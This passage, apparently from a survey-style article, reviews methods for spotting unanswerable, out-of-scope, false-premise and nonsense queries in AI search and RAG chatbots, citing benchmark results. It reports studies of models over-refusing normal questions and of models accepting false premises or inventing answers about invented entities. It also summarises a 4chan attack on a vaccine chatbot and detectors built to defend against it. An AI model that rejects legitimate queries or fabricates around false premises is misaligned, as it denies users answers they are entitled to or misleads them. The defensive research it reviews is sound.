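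The average weather query lies at (2, 0). Around the averages, the variance is 0.5 along the first coordinate and 0.125 along the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a point (a, b) to the weather average is therefore (a − 2)²/0.5 + b²/0.125. The table shows scores for three new queries with invented positions. The last column uses k = 2 and omits the scaling to length 1.

| Query | Position | Softmax confidence | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to second-nearest query |
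|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| will it rain on sunday | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.99995 | −5.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| does humid weather spoil bread dough | (0.2, 0) | 0.69 | −0.8 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| what temperature does a promise fold at | (4, 3) | 0.9999999 | −8.0 | 80 | 3.2 |

Softmax confidence and energy both rate the promise query as the most familiar of the three and the bread question as the most suspicious. Both distance scores rate the promise query as by far the most suspicious. The distance scores are correct in this case, since the tool could probably answer the bread question from its pages on cooking and weather. The classifier's uncertainty is only about which of those two topics the question belongs to.

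The confidence scores fail because they depend on how far a point lies from the border between the categories, and the promise query is far from both that border and every known query. The energy score fails too, because the weather logit keeps growing as a point moves to the right. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this behaviour is general among classifiers built from ReLUs, a common network component that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Far from the training data, such a classifier behaves like the straight-line formulas in the example, so it is almost always highly confident.

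This result applies only loosely to search, because many embedding models scale every text's vector to the same length, so no query can be arbitrarily far away. A distance score can also mark easy queries as unfamiliar because of gaps in the log. If the log happened to contain no questions about baking in humid weather, for example, such questions would count as unfamiliar even if they were easy to answer.

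### Requests that an assistant does not support

Developers of voice assistants and customer-service chatbots had to deal with unfamiliar queries before AI search summaries existed. These systems support a fixed list of intents, such as transferring money or setting a reminder, and should recognise a request that matches none of them as out of scope. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for this, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten areas, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests.

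Many earlier tests took their out-of-scope examples from different datasets. Larson and colleagues instead paid online workers to write both the in-scope and out-of-scope requests, so the two kinds have the same style and often similar topics. For example, "how high are the rewards on my discover card" is in scope, while "what's the extended zipcode for my address" is not.

The classifiers sorted supported requests well but often failed to recognise unsupported ones. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, sorted 96.2% of the supported requests correctly. When requests below a confidence threshold were treated as out of scope, it recognised 52.3% of the out-of-scope requests. The chatbot toolkit Rasa recognised the most, 66%, after training on 250 out-of-scope examples. In another experiment, BERT recognised only 40.4% after training with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as additional out-of-scope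 examples. Those sentences are probably too unlike requests to an assistant to teach a classifier which requests the assistant doesn't support.

Researchers still use CLINC150. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses it to test boundaries drawn around clusters of embeddings, and *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses its out-of-scope requests to check whether a method can leave a text uncategorized.

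### A boundary around a knowledge base

A chatbot that answers from a fixed set of documents, its knowledge base, is closer to a search summary system because it also retrieves material and has a language model write the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested whether small detectors could keep unsuitable queries from reaching such a chatbot. The version published in 2026 has a more cautious title, *Knowing When Not to Answer*.

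Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues started with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings of the knowledge base vary most. Each embedding has 768 numbers, and the components reduce these to a much shorter list. Some components have a recognisable theme, such as one in the COVID-19 material on which questions about who can safely get the vaccine scored highest. From the 200 components with the most variance, they selected a smaller set either by variance again or by how well each component separated valid queries from out-of-domain ones in a statistical test. The two selections gave broadly similar accuracy.

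The simplest detector, the ε-ball rule, then works as follows:

1. Compute the query's embedding and project it onto the selected components.
2. Find all labelled training queries within a radius r of the result.
3. Accept or reject the query according to the majority label among them.
4. If there are none, reject the query.

One variant replaces the ball with a cube, and another uses a box whose sides have different lengths. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also trained three standard classifiers on the shortened embeddings: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clusters.

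The first test covered 16 domains, including COVID-19, substance use, chess, cooking and law. For each domain, half the queries came from it and half from other domains, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Most methods averaged above 0.9. ODIN reached 0.957, nearest neighbours 0.952 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.930. The ε-ball rule scored 0.909 with only about seven components, while logistic regression needed about 140 to reach 0.951. But telling a chess question from a cooking question is easy, so these scores are weak evidence of how the methods would do on harder cases.

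The harder cases came from an attack on VIRA, a public chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines, by users of the message board 4chan. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained the detectors as a developer might before any real attack, using valid COVID-19 questions and hostile queries written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They tested the detectors on more questions and queries of these two kinds, and on 201 queries from the attack that they had labelled by hand. The table gives accuracies with components selected by variance.

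| Detector | Average over 16 domains | Simulated attack | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-ball | 0.909 | 0.937 | 0.682 |
| ε-cube | 0.902 | 0.937 | 0.766 |
| Logistic regression | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.582 |
| Support vector machine | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.597 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.924 | 0.806 | 0.607 |

ODIN, the best method on average in the 16 domains, fell to 0.35 on the real attack.

The cube looks like the most robust detector in the table because it rejected every query. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report that it found no neighbours for any of the 201 queries, so it rejected all of them by default. This was correct for 154 queries, which gives an accuracy of 0.766. The other 47 were legitimate questions, although they arrived during an attack. The box variant also found no neighbours and got the same score. The highest accuracy for any geometric rule or trained classifier was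 0.771, or 155 correct decisions, one more than rejecting everything.

The cube's settings suggest how this happened. For the simulated attack, tuning had set the cube's side to 0.01, a twelfth of the side used for COVID-19 in the 16-domain test. Even so, 44% of the test queries had neighbours within the cube. If about half of the test queries were valid, most of the valid ones must have been nearly identical to a training query. A rule that accepted only near-copies could therefore do very well on the simulated attack but reject every legitimate question that a real person had worded differently.

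ODIN erred in the opposite direction. At 0.35 it made about 130 mistakes. At most 47 of these could have been legitimate queries it rejected, so it must have accepted more than half of the 154 out-of-domain queries.

### The detectors against a language model

Another test used 300 queries. Half were COVID-19 questions that GPT-4o had reworded to share as few words as possible with the originals, and half were random queries from the 4chan attack, which counted as out-of-domain. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared their detectors with GPT-4o, which received examples of both kinds and classified each query.

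| Detector | Valid queries accepted (of 150) | Out-of-domain queries caught (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| ε-box | 50 | 119 |
| ε-ball | 73 | 98 |
| Logistic regression | 71 | 87 |
| Support vector machine | 107 | 57 |
| Gaussian mixture | 134 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 126 | 89 |

The Gaussian mixture was the most accurate of the small detectors, with 182 of 300 decisions correct, but it caught less than a third of the out-of-domain queries. GPT-4o caught 41 more of them and wrongly refused 8 more valid queries. It clearly performed better, although Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Today's models would probably do better than GPT-4o.

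The small detectors take microseconds per query, while GPT-4o took about three seconds. The microseconds presumably exclude the time to compute the embedding, but a search engine may need one for retrieval anyway. Three seconds is a long delay if the system runs the check on every search. The delay matters less if GPT-4o checks only the queries that a fast detector flags as doubtful, but the fast detector would then have to avoid accepting most of the bad ones outright, as the mixture did here.

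The counts probably make all the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. In the hand-labelled sample, 47 of the 201 attack queries, or 23%, were legitimate. If the same share applies to the 150 random ones, about 35 of them were counted as out-of-domain even though the chatbot should have answered them.

### What happened to the answers

A detector is useful for search summaries only if the queries it flags get worse answers. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had the chatbot answer the 300 queries, and human raters scored the answers from 1 to 5. Relevance averaged 4.71 for valid queries and 4.37 for out-of-domain ones, a statistically significant difference. Correctness averaged 4.43 and 4.38, and that difference was not significant. With a knowledge base on substance use, relevance fell from 3.03 to 2.31. Correctness fell from 4.33 to 4.09, which was just short of significance (p =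 0.064), so there may be a small real drop in that case.

The rated chatbot was unusual because Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had instructed it to play a character who never refuses, so that it would answer almost every query. An answer could also be rated correct without being useful, because the study defined correctness by scientific and medical standards, and the language model that repeated the ratings was given only the answer, not the question. A true statement about vaccines that ignored the user's question would therefore lose points for relevance but not for correctness.

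The Gaussian mixture looks better when judged by the relevance ratings than by the 48 out-of-domain queries it caught. Answers to those queries had an average relevance of 4.04, compared with 4.54 for the out-of-domain queries it missed. Answers to the valid queries it wrongly rejected averaged 4.34, which is also lower than the average for the queries it missed. Its score thus seems to track answer quality at least as well as it tracks the official label. The groups are small, with only 16 wrongly rejected valid queries, but the pattern suggests that some of the detector's apparent errors would have done users little harm.

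The chatbot wrote from vetted medical answers, so even an irrelevant reply usually repeated something true. Answers drawn from the open web are less likely to be correct. When Google's system answered the question about how many rocks to eat, it relied on a joke, so the overview was relevant but false.

### Why the open web has hardly any boundary

A knowledge base has a boundary because someone chose its contents. A detector can learn that chess questions fall outside a COVID-19 collection if it is given examples of questions on both topics. The boundary is harder to find when a collection is even moderately broad. The substance-use collection has 629 question-answer pairs, drawn from medical, mental health and law enforcement bodies, among others. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that such a mixture of fields makes it especially difficult to say what is in the collection's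 domain.

The web covers nearly every subject, so almost any fluent query has pages close to it. The rocks question would have been very close to the satirical excerpt that misled the system. A question about who carved the font in a small village church would be close to many pages about church fonts, although none may name the carver. A small distance shows that the web has something on the subject, but not that any page contains a true answer.

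A broad reference distribution can still be useful if the unwanted inputs differ from it in a consistent way. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter for language models that relies on this. The filter learns what ordinary, harmless prompts look like from their distances to their nearest neighbours, and flags prompts that look different. After training only on general English text, it reached an AUROC of 0.996 on programming and 0.998 on human resources, and its performance varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages. Harmful requests seem to have enough in common to stand apart from ordinary use, but the queries that a search system mishandles, such as the single word "disregard", are more varied.

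A search company could avoid the need for a boundary by using past searches as the training queries and labelling each one by whether reviewers had marked its summary good or bad. The ε-ball rule would then take a majority vote among the past searches near a new query. Once reviewers had marked a few dozen invented sayings, the rule might reject the next one. It would also tend to reject "had the radish meaning", because that query is about a real but obscure saying and lies close to the invented ones. A query of a kind that nobody had reviewed would have no useful neighbours.

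False premises are even harder to detect with a distance score. Changing "physics" to "chemistry" in the question about Einstein's Nobel Prize should barely move the query in the embedding space, just as it barely changes the perplexity. The false version would therefore score as one of the best-covered questions on the web.

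## Recognising false premises and fluent nonsense

The question "when did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" falsely assumes that he won that prize. It still passes tests of wording and topic because Einstein did win a Nobel Prize and there is one in Chemistry.

Linguists call the things a question takes for granted its presuppositions. The question "What year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" presupposes that he won that prize, and answering with any year implies that he did. A summary that replied "1921", the year of his physics prize, would mislead the reader without containing a false sentence.

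Fluent nonsense has presuppositions too. "What temperature does a promise fold at" assumes that promises fold at a certain temperature. A detector can reject this question from the meanings of the words alone, because a promise is not the kind of thing that folds. It needs a historical fact to reject a question that assumes Einstein won the chemistry prize, since he could have won it. But hardly any web page would state that promises don't fold, so sources are less useful against nonsense than against false premises.

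A developer can train a classifier on labelled questions, ask a general language model to judge each question, or extract the presuppositions and check them against sources.

### Training a classifier

To build a classifier, a developer collects questions with true and false premises, labels them, and trains a model to tell them apart. Two early datasets of such questions date from 2023. CREPE took its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about 25% of them had a false premise. FalseQA contained questions of both kinds, which were used to fine-tune language models, meaning to give existing models extra training on a narrow task.

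In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) applied the FalseQA recipe to a 7-billion-parameter model. The false-premise examples came from Cancer-Myth, a set of physician-verified questions that a language model wrote from common cancer myths. The normal examples were general science questions from another dataset. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

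The fine-tuned model scored 4 or 5 on 89% of new cancer questions with false premises. But it got the lowest score on every normal cancer question, meaning it objected to a true premise. It had probably learned to object to questions about cancer, since all the cancer questions in its training had false premises.

A better training set would pair each false question with a true one that differs only in the premise, such as the Einstein question with "physics" in place of "chemistry". Another dataset, Syn-QA², has pairs like this, made by swapping one name in a fact from the database Wikidata. One of the false questions asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. But no set of pairs can cover every fact a small classifier will need. After learning from the Einstein pair, the classifier would still need to know that Linus Pauling did win the chemistry prize.

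### Asking a model to judge the question

Large language models already contain many facts, so a developer can ask one whether a question makes sense. An early example dates from 2020, after Kevin Lacker found that OpenAI's new GPT-3 model answered absurd questions as readily as sensible ones. When he asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered that the sun has one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then began the prompt with a description of a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense.

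*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a version of this prompt with more examples. GPT-3 gave the "yo be real" reply to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and missed one about the volume of a square. It gave the same reply to 7 of 36 sensible questions, a false-alarm rate of 19%. Five of those seven asked for things GPT-3 could not have known, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

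The choice of examples had a large effect. At first GPT-3 rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because the only examples that began with "how" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" questions fixed this. GPT-3 also rejected six of eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples. One of these asked where people learn to play the piano, and the matching example asked the same about rocks.

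In 2022 a LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, revived the idea with a shorter prompt. Willison shared the prompt with other developers in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) added "I don't know" as a permitted reply and asked about 25 questions. GPT-3 labelled three meaningful ones as nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. The sample is tiny, but the result supports his suspicion, and a detector that made this error would share the main weakness of query logs and perplexity.

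Current models contain far more knowledge than GPT-3, but prompting them to look for false premises can still make them challenge far too many normal questions. Wang and colleagues tried several prompts on Google's Gemini 3 Flash with questions about cancer. The table shows how often its answers got the top score, which required fully correcting a false premise or answering a normal question without challenging it.

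| Prompt | Sources | False premises fully corrected | Normal questions answered normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | None | 29% | 100% |
| First judge whether there is a false premise | None | 92% | 5% |
| First judge whether there is a false premise | Web search | 28% | 99% |
| Tuned on false-premise questions | None | 97% | 21% |
| Tuned on both kinds of question | None | 50% | 96% |

In this test, the preliminary judgement barely worked as a detector of false premises. Without sources, it found one in almost every query. With web search, it let most false premises through and corrected no more of them than the plain prompt did.

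The last two prompts came from an automatic method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise its score. Optimising only on questions with false premises produced a prompt that made the model object to most questions. Optimising on questions both with and without false premises produced the best compromise in the table, although the model still failed to fully correct half of the false premises.

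### Checking each presupposition

*Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) proposed verifying a question's presuppositions separately. Many later systems follow roughly these steps:

1. A language model lists the presuppositions as separate statements.
2. The system retrieves passages that bear on them.
3. A model compares each statement with the passages and decides whether it is true.
4. If every statement passes, the system answers the question. Otherwise it corrects the false one.

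For the Einstein question, the result might look like this:

| Presupposition | What the pages show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein was a real person | Many biographies | True |
| There is a Nobel Prize in Chemistry | The prize's official site | True |
| Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Biographies mention a physics prize, and Einstein is absent from the list of chemistry winners | False |

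The system then instructs the model to correct the last statement, and the summary explains that Einstein's prize was in physics.

That last verdict is harder to reach than it looks, because a biography that mentions a physics prize doesn't rule out a chemistry prize. Marie Curie won both. To refute the statement, the system needs a full list of chemistry winners or a page stating that Einstein won only one Nobel Prize. If retrieval returns only ordinary biographies, the strictly correct verdict is that the pages neither support nor contradict the statement.

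The 2021 study kept this distinction in its labels. Its annotators marked each of 462 presuppositions as "verifiable" if the Wikipedia page linked to the question asserted or implied it, and otherwise as "not verifiable", which is a weaker label than "false".

A search summary system that treats every unsupported premise as false will make new errors. The question about the village church font presupposes that somebody carved it, which is surely true even if no page mentions it. The question about whether promises fold would get the same verdict, because no page discusses that either, so sources alone can't distinguish a meaningless question from an obscure one. Sources can also support a false premise, as the excerpt from The Onion would for the rocks question.

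Wang and colleagues found that checking presuppositions is the weak step. To rule out extraction errors, they gave models a correct list of presuppositions and asked whether each was true or false. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false statements from Syn-QA² and accepted 76% of the true ones. On the cancer questions, it rejected 96% of the false statements but accepted only 31% of the true ones. Qwen2.5, a small open model, accepted only 9% of the true Syn-QA² statements when given all the available passages, so it came close to calling every statement false.

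Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to reject whatever they can't prove. Personal details in medical questions may add to the problem. One of the cancer questions mentions a nephew with retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, and no public source could confirm his diagnosis.

Errors also compound, because most questions have several presuppositions. If a system accepts each true presupposition 76% of the time and its errors are independent, a question with three true presuppositions passes all the checks only 44% of the time.

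Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 67% of the false premises about cancer when it went through all the steps with web search, compared with 29% with the plain prompt. But it answered only 61% of the normal questions normally.

The results were much better on (QA)², a dataset of real search engine queries. With web search and no special instructions, Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 82% of the false premises and answered 99% of the normal questions normally. Extracting and checking the presuppositions raised the first figure to 88% but lowered the second to 91%. The presuppositions of everyday queries are presumably easier to confirm than those of medical ones.

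That trade is poor if few questions have false premises. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions that people had put to a chatbot and estimated the share with false premises at about 13%. Out of 1,000 such questions, the extra steps would fully correct about 8 more false premises and make about 70 normal answers worse. When scores were weighted by that share, the plain prompt did best of the methods they compared. The share may be higher in specialist subjects, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and the extra steps would have more to correct there.

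### Subtler false premises

Early datasets used falsehoods that people spot at once, and *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models handle these easily. Its own questions hide the false premise behind several steps of reasoning. In an invented example, "which sea borders the country where Mozart was born" seems reasonable until someone works out that the country is Austria, which has no coast.

*PhantomBench* (2026) uses more than 60,000 invented terms and entities in 17 categories. None of the 23 models it tested reliably declined to answer questions about them. The models often recognised that a thing didn't exist when asked whether it did, but they did worse when the question assumed that it existed. The largest model in each family often made up more than the smaller ones did.

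*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports a similar effect with 300 false premises placed in routine requests, such as one to summarise the educational philosophy of Stanford's current president, Elon Musk. Models often carry out the task without correcting the premise, even when they know it is false.

Both studies support checking premises separately before the system starts to write, because a model answering a question can miss a false premise that it would reject if asked about it alone. However, separate checks rejected many true premises in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

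### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 tests models on fluent nonsense in professional language. According to Gostev's project page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, it has 40 questions on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev used 13 techniques to write them, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it makes no sense. Three judge models place each answer in one of three categories:

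- clear pushback, if the answer rejects the premise
- partial challenge, if it points out problems but still works with the premise
- accepted nonsense, if it treats the question as valid

Arena, a company that compares AI models, published results for 88 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The judges agreed about 80% of the time. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%. The best OpenAI and Google models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, both reached 48%.

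Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13% despite having 685 billion parameters, compared with Qwen 3.5's 397 billion. Newer models did not always do better either. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell back to 37%, and the chat version of GPT-5.5, which Gostev added in May 2026, pushed back clearly on 34 of the 100 questions. Arena suggests that nonsense detection depends on specific training choices, which would explain why models of similar ability differ so much.

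All 100 prompts in the benchmark are nonsense, so a model that objected to every question would score 100%. The pushback rate therefore measures how often a model detects nonsense, but not how often it raises false alarms by rejecting sensible queries. Even the small GPT-3 test from 2020 included sensible questions. Leaving them out is a serious gap for anyone choosing a detector, because high detection rates often came with high false-alarm rates in the cancer tests.

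Ashita Orbis' critique, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, objects instead that the scoring mixes recognition with style. A model that recognises nonsense but tries to help anyway can get the same zero as one that misses it. One question applied the invented term "fiduciary intensity" to a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the answer zero.

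Orbis is right about the scoring rules, but the effect on the results seems small. A search of 3,242 zero-scoring answers for explicit phrases like "not a real concept" found 194, or 6%. On the scale from 0 to 2, counting those as partial challenges would raise OpenAI's average from 0.769 to 0.782 and DeepSeek's from 0.428 to 0.483, both still far below Anthropic's 1.352. A broader search that included words like "metaphor" matched 25% of the zero-scoring answers, but those words were more common in bad answers than in good ones, so they are poor evidence of recognition.

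A zero for the "fiduciary intensity" answer seems fair for a search summary, because a reader given a scoring system for an invented legal term may well keep believing the term is real. A separate detector only has to flag the query, so the style of the answer doesn't matter. Some models might do better in that role than their BullshitBench scores imply.

The judges are another source of error. Orbis found that its three judges were not unanimous on 30% of answers, and that the GPT judge rated OpenAI's models about 0.26 points higher than the other two did. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.664, just under the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions. Small differences between models on the leaderboard therefore mean little, but errors of this size could not explain the gap between 2% and 91%.

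### Whether more reasoning helps

Having models write out more intermediate reasoning before they answer did not reliably improve their scores on BullshitBench, even though it gives them more chances to notice that something is wrong with a question. In several model families, it lowered the score. Orbis compared 25 pairs of results for the same model at different reasoning levels and found that more reasoning lowered the score in 11, raised it in 8 and made no significant difference in 6. Anthropic's models gained 0.04 points on average, while OpenAI's lost 0.09 and those of the Chinese company Moonshot lost 0.27.

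Orbis attributes much of the harm to length. Reasoning made Claude's answers slightly shorter and most other models' answers longer, and the scoring rules penalise an answer in which the help outweighs the objection. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation, so length is at most a partial explanation.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which such training concentrates. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

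Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, got a more favourable result. They turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with evidence. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% at the most insistent level.

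Some of the gain from reasoning may come from general scepticism. With reasoning on, the smaller of two Qwen 3 models handled 67% of false claims correctly, up from 55%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 77% to 70%. Other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, improved on both true and false claims.

The type of question probably explains much of the conflict. Every claim in the study by Sathyanathan and colleagues had a verdict from experts, fact-checkers or Wikipedia, so a model that reasons for longer may recall the relevant facts. An invented legal term has no such facts to recall. Arena proposes that reasoning training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so it uses extra reasoning to construct an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but their answers often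 don't mention this, which fits Arena's explanation.

Reasoning has a different effect when the task is to check a premise. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 68% of the true Syn-QA² statements when it had four retrieved passages, but only 53% when it also reasoned. With web search, reasoning made no difference. Reasoning may push a model further towards whatever it is prompted to find, which is an answer when it responds to a query and a fault when it checks a premise. If so, a developer should measure the effect of reasoning separately for the detector and for the model that writes the summary.

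### Hypotheticals, jokes and new slang

Some queries contain a false statement on purpose, and others contain one only if the system reads them too literally. A false-premise detector can easily reject both.

"How long would it take to walk to the moon" only supposes that someone could walk there, as the word "would" shows, and a good answer divides the distance by a walking speed. A careful extraction step would list only the premise that the moon is some distance away. If it also listed that people can walk to the moon, the check would reject a good question. GPT-3 did not make this mistake in the 2020 test, where it treated all six questions about physically impossible feats as sensible, but it got four of the answers wrong, and its output included the claim that a person can walk to Mars.

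Jokes have premises that nobody means as fact. A strict premise check would reject "Why did the chicken cross the road?" because no source confirms that a particular chicken crossed a road. Searching for the exact wording would prevent this, because many pages repeat the joke, but it would not help with a new joke that no page contains yet.

Slang causes trouble when a system interprets it literally. In recent slang, a performer who "ate and left no crumbs" did extremely well. The query "why did she eat and leave no crumbs at the grammys" has a true premise if she performed well, but a literal reading turns it into a false claim about a meal. A current model should interpret this expression correctly. When an expression is new, though, few pages explain it and the training data may not contain it, so the system has little evidence to distinguish it from an invented phrase.

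*PhantomBench* suggests that models have trouble telling invented terms from rare real ones, since their behaviour on the former predicts their behaviour on the latter. Training a model to decline more queries about invented terms could therefore make it decline more queries about new slang. To measure this side effect, a developer could test each detector on equal numbers of invented phrases and real expressions that are only a few weeks old.

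## Checking whether the retrieved pages can support an answer

A web search can settle some cases that a model cannot judge from the wording alone. For example, many pages now explain "ate and left no crumbs", but no page explained the badger saying before people began to share it, so a system that examines its search results might be able to tell the two apart.

The system has to check what the retrieved passages contain, not just count them. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a semantic search, which ranks passages by the distance between embeddings, always returns its top few passages, even when its index does not contain the answer.

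### Predicting a failed search

Researchers were estimating the quality of search results long before language models began to write answers from them. Query performance prediction is the task of making this estimate without anyone judging the results. *Predicting Query Performance* (Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft, 2002) introduced the clarity score, which compares how often words appear in the results with how often they appear in the whole collection. A few words are much more common in results about one topic than in the collection, whereas results that mix several topics have a vocabulary more like the collection's.

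To compute the score, the system finds documents that contain at least one word of the query and gives more weight to those whose wording makes the query more likely. It then averages the word frequencies in these documents. If P(w|Q) is the resulting frequency of a word w for a query Q, and P_coll(w) is the word's frequency in the whole collection, then:

clarity = sum over all words w of P(w|Q) × log₂[P(w|Q) / P_coll(w)]

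This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical.

The table gives invented frequencies for two queries. To keep the sum short, it treats all other words as if they were one word.

| Word | Whole collection | Results for "how many rocks should i eat" | Results for "a swan won't prevent a hurricane meaning" |
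|---|---|---|---|
| rocks | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| eat | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| swan | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| hurricane | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| all other words | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

For the first query, "rocks" and "eat" each contribute 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.0625), or 0.5 bits. The other words contribute 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75), or −0.29 bits, so the clarity is 0.71 bits. For the second query, "swan" and "hurricane" contribute 0.125 bits each and the other words contribute nothing, so the clarity is 0.25 bits. A threshold of 0.5 bits would flag the invented saying, whose results mix storms with swans, but not the question about rocks, because a few pages that all discuss eating rocks are coherent.

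Cronen-Townsend and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. One of their test topics was the finances of the telephone company MCI, and one query wrongly expanded the name to "Multiport Communications Interface". The results were coherent, but none were relevant.

The score still worked fairly well on average. In several test collections, its rank correlation with the quality of the results was between 0.37 and 0.58. But *Clarity re-visited* (2012) reports that the score predicts poorly for large web collections, partly because it also measures how varied the results are.

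Newer predictors have had limited success with AI answers. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) tested five of them on 3,610 questions that a small Llama model answered from two Wikipedia passages each. Some predictors used the search engine's relevance scores, and one measured how tightly the embeddings of the query and passages cluster. Individually, their correlations with answer quality ranged from −0.13 to 0.30, depending on the search method. Combining them with the passages' readability, general quality and perplexity gave correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. Even a correlation of 0.33 leaves about nine tenths of the variation in the ranking of answers unexplained. The predictions also got worse when the model received more passages.

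An example from Tian and colleagues helps explain the weak results. Without any passages, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the player with the most NBA MVP (most valuable player) awards. Then it received a passage about a player who had won the award a record six times. The passage was on the right subject but left out the player's name, and the model no longer answered correctly.

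### Sufficient context

A more direct check is whether the passages contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a retrieved text as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. A system can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, so it can be used on live queries.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between sufficient and insufficient passages with a question about which laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the "page not found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, but one that only explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is insufficient, even though it is closely related to the question.

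Under this definition, a reader can combine facts from several passages but cannot guess at missing ones. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the two facts together establish that the country is France. Inconclusive or contradictory text counts as insufficient.

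Joren and colleagues had language models apply the definition to 115 difficult cases that people had labelled. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 93% right with one worked example in the prompt and 87% without it. A smaller model got 88%. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text was right 81% of the time, but a live system could not do this because it does not have the correct answer. The best result was eight errors in 115 cases, so the true error rate could easily be a few points higher or lower.

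Retrieval generally made models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no retrieved text, but on only 18.6% when it had some. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any text and to 66.1% when the text was labeled insufficient. Part of that rise may be because questions for which a search finds too little are probably harder.

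Models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient. Sometimes the model had learned the missing fact in training or guessed correctly between two options. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against withholding every answer whose text is insufficient. They got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. Among the questions the models answered, this raised accuracy by up to about 10% in some tests and not at all in one.

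Their advice applies less to search summaries than to chatbots. A search summary appears beside links that readers take as its sources. If the model answered from memory, those links don't support the answer even when it is true, so the query is still mishandled.

These experiments provide little evidence about false premises, because Joren and colleagues left the false-premise questions out of one of their datasets. Ordinary biographies of Einstein would probably be labeled "insufficient" for the question about a chemistry prize. A system that withheld its summary whenever it saw that label would then miss the chance to correct the premise.

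### Cheaper and more detailed checks

Running a large model on every query to judge the search results is slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues developed a faster check called RINSE, which adds up three scores:

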